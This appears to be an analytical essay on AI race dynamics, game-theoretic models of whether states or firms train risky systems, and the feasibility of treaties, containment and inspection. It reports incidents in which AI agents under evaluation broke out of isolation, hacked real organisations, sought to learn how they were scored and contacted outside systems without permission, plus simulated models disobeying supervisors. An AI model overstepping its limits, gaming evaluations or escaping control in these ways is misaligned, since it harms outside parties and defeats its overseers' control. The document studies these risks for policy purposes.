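Two states each decide whether to train an advanced AI system or abstain. If only one trains, it gains 10 from its lead and its rival loses 10. If both train or both abstain, they stay level and each gets 0. Each trained system has an independent chance q of escaping control, in which case each state would lose 1,000. If both states train, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − q)².

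| Chance of escape (q) | What the rival does | Expected result of abstaining | Expected result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | Abstains | 0 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| 3 per cent | Trains | −10 − 30 = −40 | −59.1 |
| 0.5 per cent | Abstains | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| 0.5 per cent | Trains | −10 − 5 = −15 | −9.975 |

At 3 per cent, a state does better by abstaining whatever its rival does, so both hold back AGI out of self-interest, as Tegmark predicted, and neither needs a treaty. At 0.5 per cent, training is always the better choice, so both train and expect to lose about 10, although both would have preferred that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A binding limit would help both states, provided that each could check on the other, since a state that cheated alone would gain 5.

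The dividing line is about 1 per cent, the value of the lead divided by the harm an escape would cause. This complicates the argument for military restraint, because in this example a treaty is useful only when the two states are not afraid enough to abstain without one.

### When each state waits for the other

The example leaves almost no room for a third possibility, in which a state will abstain if its rival does but train if its rival trains. That possibility becomes important if falling behind hurts more than leading helps. Suppose a state loses 30 by falling behind and q is 2 per cent. If its rival abstains, the state gets 0 by abstaining and −10 by training. If its rival trains, the state gets −50 by abstaining and −39.6 by training. Mutual restraint and a race are then both stable.

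*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence this way and calls it a trust dilemma. In its example, a state that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control would rather cooperate, but only if its rival does too. In such a dilemma, a treaty or a credible promise could help by reassuring each side, and neither would have a reason to cheat while it believed the other was complying.

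The assumption that the two systems fail independently also matters. If both would fail for the same reason, a second system adds no danger. At q = 3 per cent, a state whose rival is already training then gets −40 by abstaining and −30 by joining. It would still join at q = 30 per cent, because the danger is the same either way and training avoids falling behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stronger version of this result for companies racing to AGI. When waiting does not protect companies from the disaster, a higher risk does not deter them, and they deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

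Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, two states either race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. They measure the cost of that loss against the value of a safe victory. For two equally capable states, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

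- if the cost is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both race;
- between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma;
- above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

In this model, a state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to catch up. A state that pauses can still win, so it gives up less than a state that abstains in the worked example. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would do great harm, but they rely on expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what defence ministries believe. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Aguirre, a co-author, is from the Future of Life Institute.

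### When safer systems raise the risk

Suppose both states in the worked example do what armed forces did with mines and adopt internal safeguards, which cut q from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Each system is now one-sixth as likely to escape, so both states decide to train. The chance of at least one escape rises from zero to about 1 per cent, and each state's expected result falls from 0 to about −10.

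Better safeguards would eventually reduce the danger again. The joint risk is highest, at about 2 per cent, when q is just under the dividing line, and falls to 0.2 per cent if engineers get q down to 0.1 per cent. But if both states had already been training with q at 3 per cent, perhaps because they underestimated the danger, the same safeguards would have cut the joint risk from 5.9 per cent to 1 per cent.

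In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar effect in a more elaborate model, which they call preliminary. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology, and their knowledge of it grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

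In one illustration with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both may hold back while one is behind. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers go faster after fitting better brakes. It matters less between bitter enemies, who would probably deploy the dangerous version anyway, so safety research is more likely to help them.

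Stafford and colleagues also found that a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are level. If the state that is behind badly wants to avoid losing and still has a fair chance of winning, it may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could compete more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency in a simplified game.

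In Stafford and colleagues' model, the danger begins when a state deploys the technology. Their results therefore apply more directly to limits on use than to limits on training.

### When only one side is afraid

Two governments may reach different estimates from the same evidence. Suppose the first state in the worked example believes q is 3 per cent, the second believes it is 0.5 per cent, and each knows what the other believes. The first will abstain whatever happens. The second can therefore train alone and expects to gain 5, so it has no reason to sign a limit that would give it 0. It would have signed if its rival had also believed q was 0.5 per cent, because without a limit it would then have expected to lose about 10.

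The fearful state expects to lose 40 and badly wants a limit, but it has little to bargain with. If it threatens to train unless its rival stops, the rival need not believe it, because the fearful state estimates that training would raise its own expected loss to 59.1.

The more fearful state could offer its rival a concession on trade or technology in return for a limit. If the limit is worth 40 to the fearful state and leaves the confident one worse off by 5, a concession worth between 5 and 40 would benefit both. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explores a related bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. In practice, though, the fearful government would have to admit how frightened it was, which would encourage its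 rival to ask for more.

### How carefully do racers race?

So far q has been fixed, but developers can make a system safer by spending more time on it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is again enmity.

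Suppose that n teams compete and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting corners when the two effects balance:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

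The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, the largest possible gap in skill between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
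| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

More enmity and more teams make a disaster more likely in these cases. More information surprisingly does too, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this last result depends on how much luck is involved. In their model, the weaker state sometimes wins, and a number m sets how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5, and 99 per cent if m is 50. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, and openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy because a state that learns it is far behind tends to give up. When even a small lead is decisive, openness is more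 dangerous because two states that find they are level will both drop their precautions. In the main simulation, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy at m = 6.

The missile race of the 1950s is one historical example. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own intercontinental missiles. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

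Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety, as they would if an AI system could escape during training. Both states then take less care, because caution reduces a state's own chance of winning while its rival shares the safety benefit.

Neither of these models includes the option of staying out of the race, so they cannot show whether fear would stop two armies from racing. They can help predict how careful the armies would be if they did race.

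### How competition erodes testing

Paul Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that armed forces may field AI systems before testing is finished if their officers believe they are in a race, even though they want reliable equipment. He does not think there is an arms race in military AI, since it accounted for only about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020.

Armed forces already accept accidents as part of their work. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 US service members, nearly a third of all who died. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance, so an organisation that wants the technology can easily persuade itself that the risk is small. Scharre cites the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger as a case of an institution distorting its own view of the danger.

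His clearest example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Vortex ring state caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Even a slow bureaucracy can rush testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

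The V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre mentions no foreign rival that the programme was trying to beat. The case is therefore good evidence that deadlines reduce testing, but weaker evidence about competition between states. It also suggests that an agreement with a rival would remove only some of the pressure to cut testing.

Competition could raise the risk in the worked example. Suppose both states are training at q = 0.5 per cent, and either can gain a lead by skipping tests, which raises its own q to 0.9 per cent. If only one state skips them, its expected payoff is about −4 instead of −10. If its rival has already skipped them, it can expect −18 from skipping them too and −24 from testing properly. Both therefore skip the tests, and the joint risk rises from 1 to 1.8 per cent.

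Scharre notes that armed forces' desire for trusted systems and effective control pushes the other way. He recommends that states strengthen this desire by investing in testing, and avoid talk of an "AI arms race" that might encourage others to take shortcuts. Spending on test ranges and safety research would also show rivals that a state is sincere, though by that standard the Pentagon's cuts to its test office suggest the opposite. Evidence of sincerity could be enough in a trust dilemma, where each side mainly needs reassurance, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would still gain by cutting corners even if it knew its rival was being careful.

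### Officials, companies and accidents

Most of these models treat each state as a single decision-maker that weighs all the harm a disaster would do. But an official who runs a weapons programme may be promoted for delivering it on time, while everyone shares the harm if the weapon escapes control. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who face an election every four years may also make choices that hurt their country in the long run.

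Private companies, which train most frontier models, have a similar reason to take more risk than a state would. Suppose a company values a lead at 10, as the state does, but would bear only 200 of the 1,000 in harm from an escape. At q = 3 per cent, the company expects to gain 4 by training alone, whereas the state would expect to lose 20. A defence ministry could therefore abstain out of fear while companies in its own country train the system. The government would have to regulate them to prevent this.

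*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether companies might slow down without regulation. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace" the frontier, which the heads of several rival companies supported. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

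The outcome depends on λ, the average risk of disaster per unit of time if both firms race. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

| Danger from racing | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
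| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety only |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms then give up less growth by waiting for safety. Faster safety research therefore encourages restraint here, whereas making the technology less dangerous encourages racing, as in the worked example.

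Fudenberg and Koh's model also allows for repeated play, unlike the one-shot models. In the middle range, each firm can keep to a safe pace because cheating would lead its rival to start racing. This threat works only if the rival finds out in time. If firms can keep their newest models secret for long enough, a firm that cheats can build a lead that makes the later race worthwhile. Openness therefore helps in this model, but it could be dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by taking fewer precautions. Inspectors are more useful when the two sides already expect restraint from each other.

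Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the threat of a later race would be a weaker deterrent if one government believed that a short lead would give it lasting military superiority.

Real governments can also learn from accidents. Knowledge grows over time in Stafford and colleagues' model, and safety research advances in Fudenberg and Koh's, but in both the first disaster ends the contest. A smaller accident might change a government's mind. Suppose a state sees a 10 per cent chance that q is 3 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that it is 0.5 per cent. Its average estimate is 0.75 per cent, so it trains. An AI system then escapes briefly and does limited damage. The state considers such an accident six times as likely if the higher figure is right, so it should now give that figure a 40 per cent chance. Its average estimate doubles to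 1.5 per cent, and it stops training.

Officials could also draw the opposite lesson. If engineers shut the system down within an hour, a defence ministry might conclude that its safeguards work and lower its estimate of q.

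## Could the interest in control support binding limits on training?

An officer who refuses to field a system that nobody can control has made a decision about equipment, and a laboratory may still build the system. To support a rule that nobody may train it, the same officer would have to accept five further claims:

- The danger arises before anyone fields the system. Otherwise an army could stay safe by leaving it on the shelf.
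- Testing and containment cannot remove the danger. If they could, engineers would repair the system, as they repaired mines.
- A rival's accident would harm other countries too. An army could otherwise just let its rival fail.
- Each side can check that the other complies. Without checks, an honest state may fall behind a cheat.
- Less capable but controllable systems meet military needs. If they don't, the limit may cost an army more security than it provides.

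### Accidents before fielding

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

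The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A general would be alarmed to learn of a raid by one of the army's own units a week after it ended, when someone else had already disclosed it.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs contacted an outside chatbot without permission, the Press Trust of India reported.

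These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has accepted it, though none caused a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that training itself is the dangerous stage, because only the September incident happened during a training run. In the other cases, developers were testing models that were already capable. An army might conclude that developers should run their evaluations more carefully, especially since faulty set-up contributed to Anthropic's breaches.

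The Pentagon's acceptance tests could not have prevented any of these incidents, because those tests come later. They all happened at private firms that supply the armed forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, cites Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A limit on what the companies may train would therefore also limit what the Pentagon can buy, even if its text never mentioned armed forces.

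A limit that covered only military laboratories would do little to reassure a rival. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power when the company's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go.

### Laws that leave defence out

Existing law mostly exempts defence. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army still has to follow the Act for the civilian version.

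The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but its Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

These exemptions are understandable, because both texts deal largely with matters such as product safety and individual rights, and states guard their freedom to run their own defence. But the same exemption would defeat a treaty against uncontrollable AI. A system that escapes from a military data centre is no safer than one that escapes from a company, and a company could avoid the limit by training its largest model under a defence contract.

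*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a more detailed draft treaty on training. Its first article requires each state to refrain from developing superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent anyone else from doing so in its jurisdiction, with no exception for armed forces.

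The draft would set two thresholds for training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without either |

The upper threshold is a tenth of the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would prohibit repeating that training run. States could keep using existing models and train narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The network in the imagined tank-hunting drone would probably fall below the lower threshold, but a new general-purpose model for planning campaigns might well exceed the upper one.

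The United States and China would initially run the council that governs the agreement, and its authorities would approve the medium-sized training runs. The Pentagon would then need approval from a body that includes China for some of its own training. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose to build up to it through confidence-building and transparency measures.

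### Would better containment be enough?

Armed forces are used to working with dangerous things that are not ready for use. They test explosives on remote ranges and keep secret computer networks physically separate from the internet. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an officer might first think of building a better test range.

The US Congress had already chosen this approach in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The act told the Secretary of Defense to create a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where the Department can experiment with, train and develop AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises the provision.

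A sandbox's value depends on how often it fails. Suppose a laboratory runs a model 50 times, and the model would cause a disaster if it got out. If the sandbox fails in 1 run in 100, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If it fails in 1 run in 10,000, the chance is only 0.5 per cent. A government might accept that risk, but as with the drone, engineers would need about 30,000 runs without an escape to demonstrate such a low failure rate by trials alone. They could not safely use a dangerous model for those trials, and a safer one might not try as hard to get out.

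Scher and colleagues doubt that developers could tell when they need such strong containment, because no reliable method predicts when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. They also argue that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling it afterwards is much harder. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running it takes far fewer, so governments would have to watch many more computers once a model is trained.

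The experimental evidence can support either side. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a test of 12 language models in simulated settings, in which some models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. No commander would tolerate that behaviour. But the models were acting out a scenario in text, and the experimenters caught the fault before anyone gave a model real weapons. An officer could therefore take the result as grounds for distrusting AI or for relying on testing.

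Some companies hope to solve the problem by having advanced AI models do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early models may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and that models able to solve them may be too dangerous to trust with the work. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how hard alignment is.

An army has reason to support a temporary limit on training if it believes that nobody can yet contain such a system reliably. To support a permanent ban, it would have to believe that nobody ever will, and the history of mines and nuclear locks gives officers little reason to think so.

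### A rival's accident and a rival's success

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority. The incidents of 2026 support this on a small scale. When OpenAI's agents intruded on an Australian government portal, Australia suffered from an American company's failure, though not seriously. A system that could copy itself to computers abroad might do far more harm. The argument applies to some advanced AI but very few weapons. A swarm of faulty drones that crashes on its own airfield, for example, would hurt only its owner.

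Hendrycks and colleagues also consider what would happen if the rival kept control. If only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Its AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, threatening the weapons other countries rely on for deterrence.

A military planner could fear a rival's success in building controllable AI more than an accident, since an accident would at least hurt the rival too. But that fear gives the planner a reason to stop only the rival's training, and the planner might want to speed up training at home. Only the fear of accidents gives both armies a reason to accept limits on their own training.

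Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on both fears, and it does not require an agreed limit on training. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country dominance. Sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

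Armed forces would prefer parts of this strategy to a treaty. They could keep developing AI weapons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider increasingly essential, and they would help enforce the limit themselves.

The strategy also carries the risk of war. Karl Mueller examines preventive attacks on AI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He notes that an attack small enough to hide may do little damage, while a large attack on American data centres could bring severe retaliation. The American AI industry is also difficult to cripple because it is large and diverse. A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its largest projects, which could make accidents harder for outsiders to detect.

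### What inspectors could check

A treaty needs something that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether a neural network is dangerous. Researchers are studying what happens inside these networks, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

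Scher and colleagues get around this problem by having inspectors count chips. Their draft would forbid anyone to keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time needed to reach the upper threshold in secret is

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

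A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need only 29 days, so inspectors would have to find sites of that size. Intelligence agencies could look for them by tracking chip sales and electricity use and encouraging insiders to report. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that states probably did not run large secret AI facilities, but might build them as they came to see what was at stake.

Better algorithms would weaken these checks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the 16 hidden chips could match the original five-year run in about 67 days. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general models more capable, and inspectors would interview the researchers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but some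 of them may work on secret military projects.

Counting chips can show how large a training run is, but not whether its owners will be able to control the result. A limit on size is therefore easier to check than a requirement that the system be controllable, though such a requirement would come closer to what both commanders and safety advocates want.

Checks also carry a military risk. In the same collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart and both are deeply built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also see military and industrial secrets. The right-hand column of this table applies their argument to the kinds of checks in the draft.

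| What inspectors check | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are and how many there are | A country's total computing power, and which sites to attack |
| Whether chips are training a model or running one | When the armed forces are using AI most heavily, perhaps just before an operation |
| Which training methods developers use | Valuable algorithms and the nature of the training data |
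| What researchers are working on | Who works on secret projects, and what those projects are for |

Scher and colleagues think preventing superintelligence justifies the risk of leaks. They hope engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, which would reduce the need for visits, but inspectors would need continuous physical access at first.

Vaynman and Volpe prefer an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose members would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Members might require separate hardware, particular safety procedures, or watermarks that others could verify. These measures could help inspectors check compliance with a limit on military use, but they would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

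### Could armed forces manage with less capable AI?

Many military tasks do not need a frontier model. Software that recognises tanks, schedules repairs or plans a supply route can be narrow, and commanders may prefer narrow software because testers can examine it more thoroughly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, armed forces could keep using such tools and the general-purpose models they already had.

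Nuclear weapons also make a country less dependent on having the best AI. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a complicated operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. A nuclear power that falls behind in AI would therefore still have a strong defence against invasion.

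His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not cover every threat to those that have them. A rival with better AI might still win a limited war or break into important computer networks. An air defence system that works well against today's missiles could fail once a stronger model plans their routes. Whether a system is good enough depends partly on what the enemy has, so officers will accept weaker AI only if they trust the checks on their rival.

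#### Military voices for racing and for a ban

In his article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, for Marine Corps University Press, Ben Zweibelson (2026) makes a military case for winning the race to AGI. He warns that an authoritarian state that reached AGI first might use it to destroy all opposition. He wants democracies to lead, protect their laboratories from theft, and slow China and Russia with sanctions and chip export controls. He thinks it would be difficult to get authoritarian governments to accept genuine restrictions.

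His description of AGI fits poorly with this advice. He writes that nuclear weapons do only what their designers intended, whereas AGI could turn on its operators, perhaps without their noticing. In one of his fictional scenarios, the leaders of 27 countries promise that humans will control a new AI defence network, and a week later the operators find they can no longer access it. He concedes that reckless racing could destroy humanity just as quickly as losing to a hostile regime.

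His main answer is a long lead. If China were only three to six months behind, the United States might not have time to make its AGI safe, whereas a lead of one or two years might allow it to slow down at the dangerous stage. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which would be shorter than the lead his plan requires. A longer lead would also be dangerous, because Zweibelson also thinks that a country about to lose the race might attack first, even with nuclear weapons.

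The Future of Life Institute lists Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, among the signatories of its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. According to CyberScoop, the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed "safely and controllably".

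Armed forces could easily share the first condition, but a commander does not need a weapon to have public support. The institute's own polling suggests that Americans would welcome a delay. Fortune (2025) reported that 64 per cent of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation.

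Mullen's signature shows that someone who has held the highest post in the US armed forces can support a limit on development, but not how far his reasons were military. As a retired officer, he also no longer has to answer for falling behind China. Zweibelson and the statement's supporters both fear that humans could lose control of such a system. They differ mainly on whether it is possible to get rivals to stop.

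#### What Congress has asked the Pentagon to study

US law gives serving officers a reason to think about control, but not about limits on training. Section 1535 of the same defence act required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, whose members include the second most senior officer of each service. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section's text.

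Congress told the committee to:

- forecast the path of technologies that could lead to AGI;
- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against it;
- examine how commanders can keep oversight of AI and how people can override it.

The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare points out. It also does not direct the committee to consider a limit on training or an agreement with another country. Congress treated AGI as something the Pentagon should prepare to adopt under human control and to face in enemy hands.

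The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. If the committee concludes that people could not reliably override such a system, its report could become the best military evidence yet for restraint. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

### Training only after evidence of control

A conditional limit, which falls between a ban and free competition, would let developers train beyond a threshold once they have shown evidence of control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends a "conditional" treaty along these lines. It describes a threshold for computing power as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk, so whether a project above the threshold could go ahead would depend on other evidence.

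A developer planning a large run might first have to train a smaller model and show that staff could interrupt it mid-task, that it stayed inside its test environment, and that independent testers had searched it for dangerous abilities. Reviewers could then approve a run up to the next threshold, where the developer would have to stop and repeat the process.

OpenAI imposed a condition of this kind on itself in September 2026. After its agents acted outside their bounds, it paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI would judge those safeguards itself, so this was the company's equivalent of an internal safeguard. Outsiders might want a say because of OpenAI's record. It had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and the unauthorised contact with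 an outside chatbot came about three weeks after that run restarted. OpenAI has not said that the same run was involved.

The main technical difficulty is that reviewers would have to judge a larger model from the behaviour of a smaller one. More frequent reviews would narrow the gap between the two models but add to the total time. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations would take two stages if a developer increased computation tenfold each time, and five if it tripled it. If each review took three months, the smaller steps would add nine months. Even then, a new ability could appear between two thresholds.

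#### What armed forces could accept

Officers would find much of a conditional limit on training familiar, because it resembles the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons but would apply at an earlier stage. Unlike a permanent ban, it would also leave open the possibility of more capable AI, and it would give each army some assurance about its rival's systems.

Governments would be much less willing to let foreign inspectors decide whether a national project may continue. A compromise might let each country's own reviewers examine the evidence and give the other side a summary. The other side would then have to trust those reviewers, who would be under pressure from their own government to approve the training run.

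Evidence of control can also be useful to an enemy. To prove that it can stop a model, a developer may have to describe the failures it found, which could show an opponent how to confuse the model or shut it down in battle. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, think sharing test results can reveal what a model does with less risk of revealing how engineers built it. They suggest that countries could test models together in private exercises, much as they hold joint war games. Such exercises would protect the model's design better than an inspection of the training site, but they would not keep its weaknesses secret. Shoker and colleagues also caution that such tests give only a partial view of what a model can do.

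The hardest objection concerns a country that passes the test. Its AI would be both very capable and obedient, which a rival might fear more than a system nobody could use. The leading country could promise not to exploit its advantage, but Patell and Guest explain why others might not believe it. The gains from breaking the promise could become far larger than any penalty other countries could impose, and the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or lose office.

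An army that expects to pass first may therefore support a conditional limit that its rival rejects. Negotiators could require both countries to pass before either goes further, giving each a reason to share its methods of control. But the slower country could then hold the faster one back by failing on purpose.
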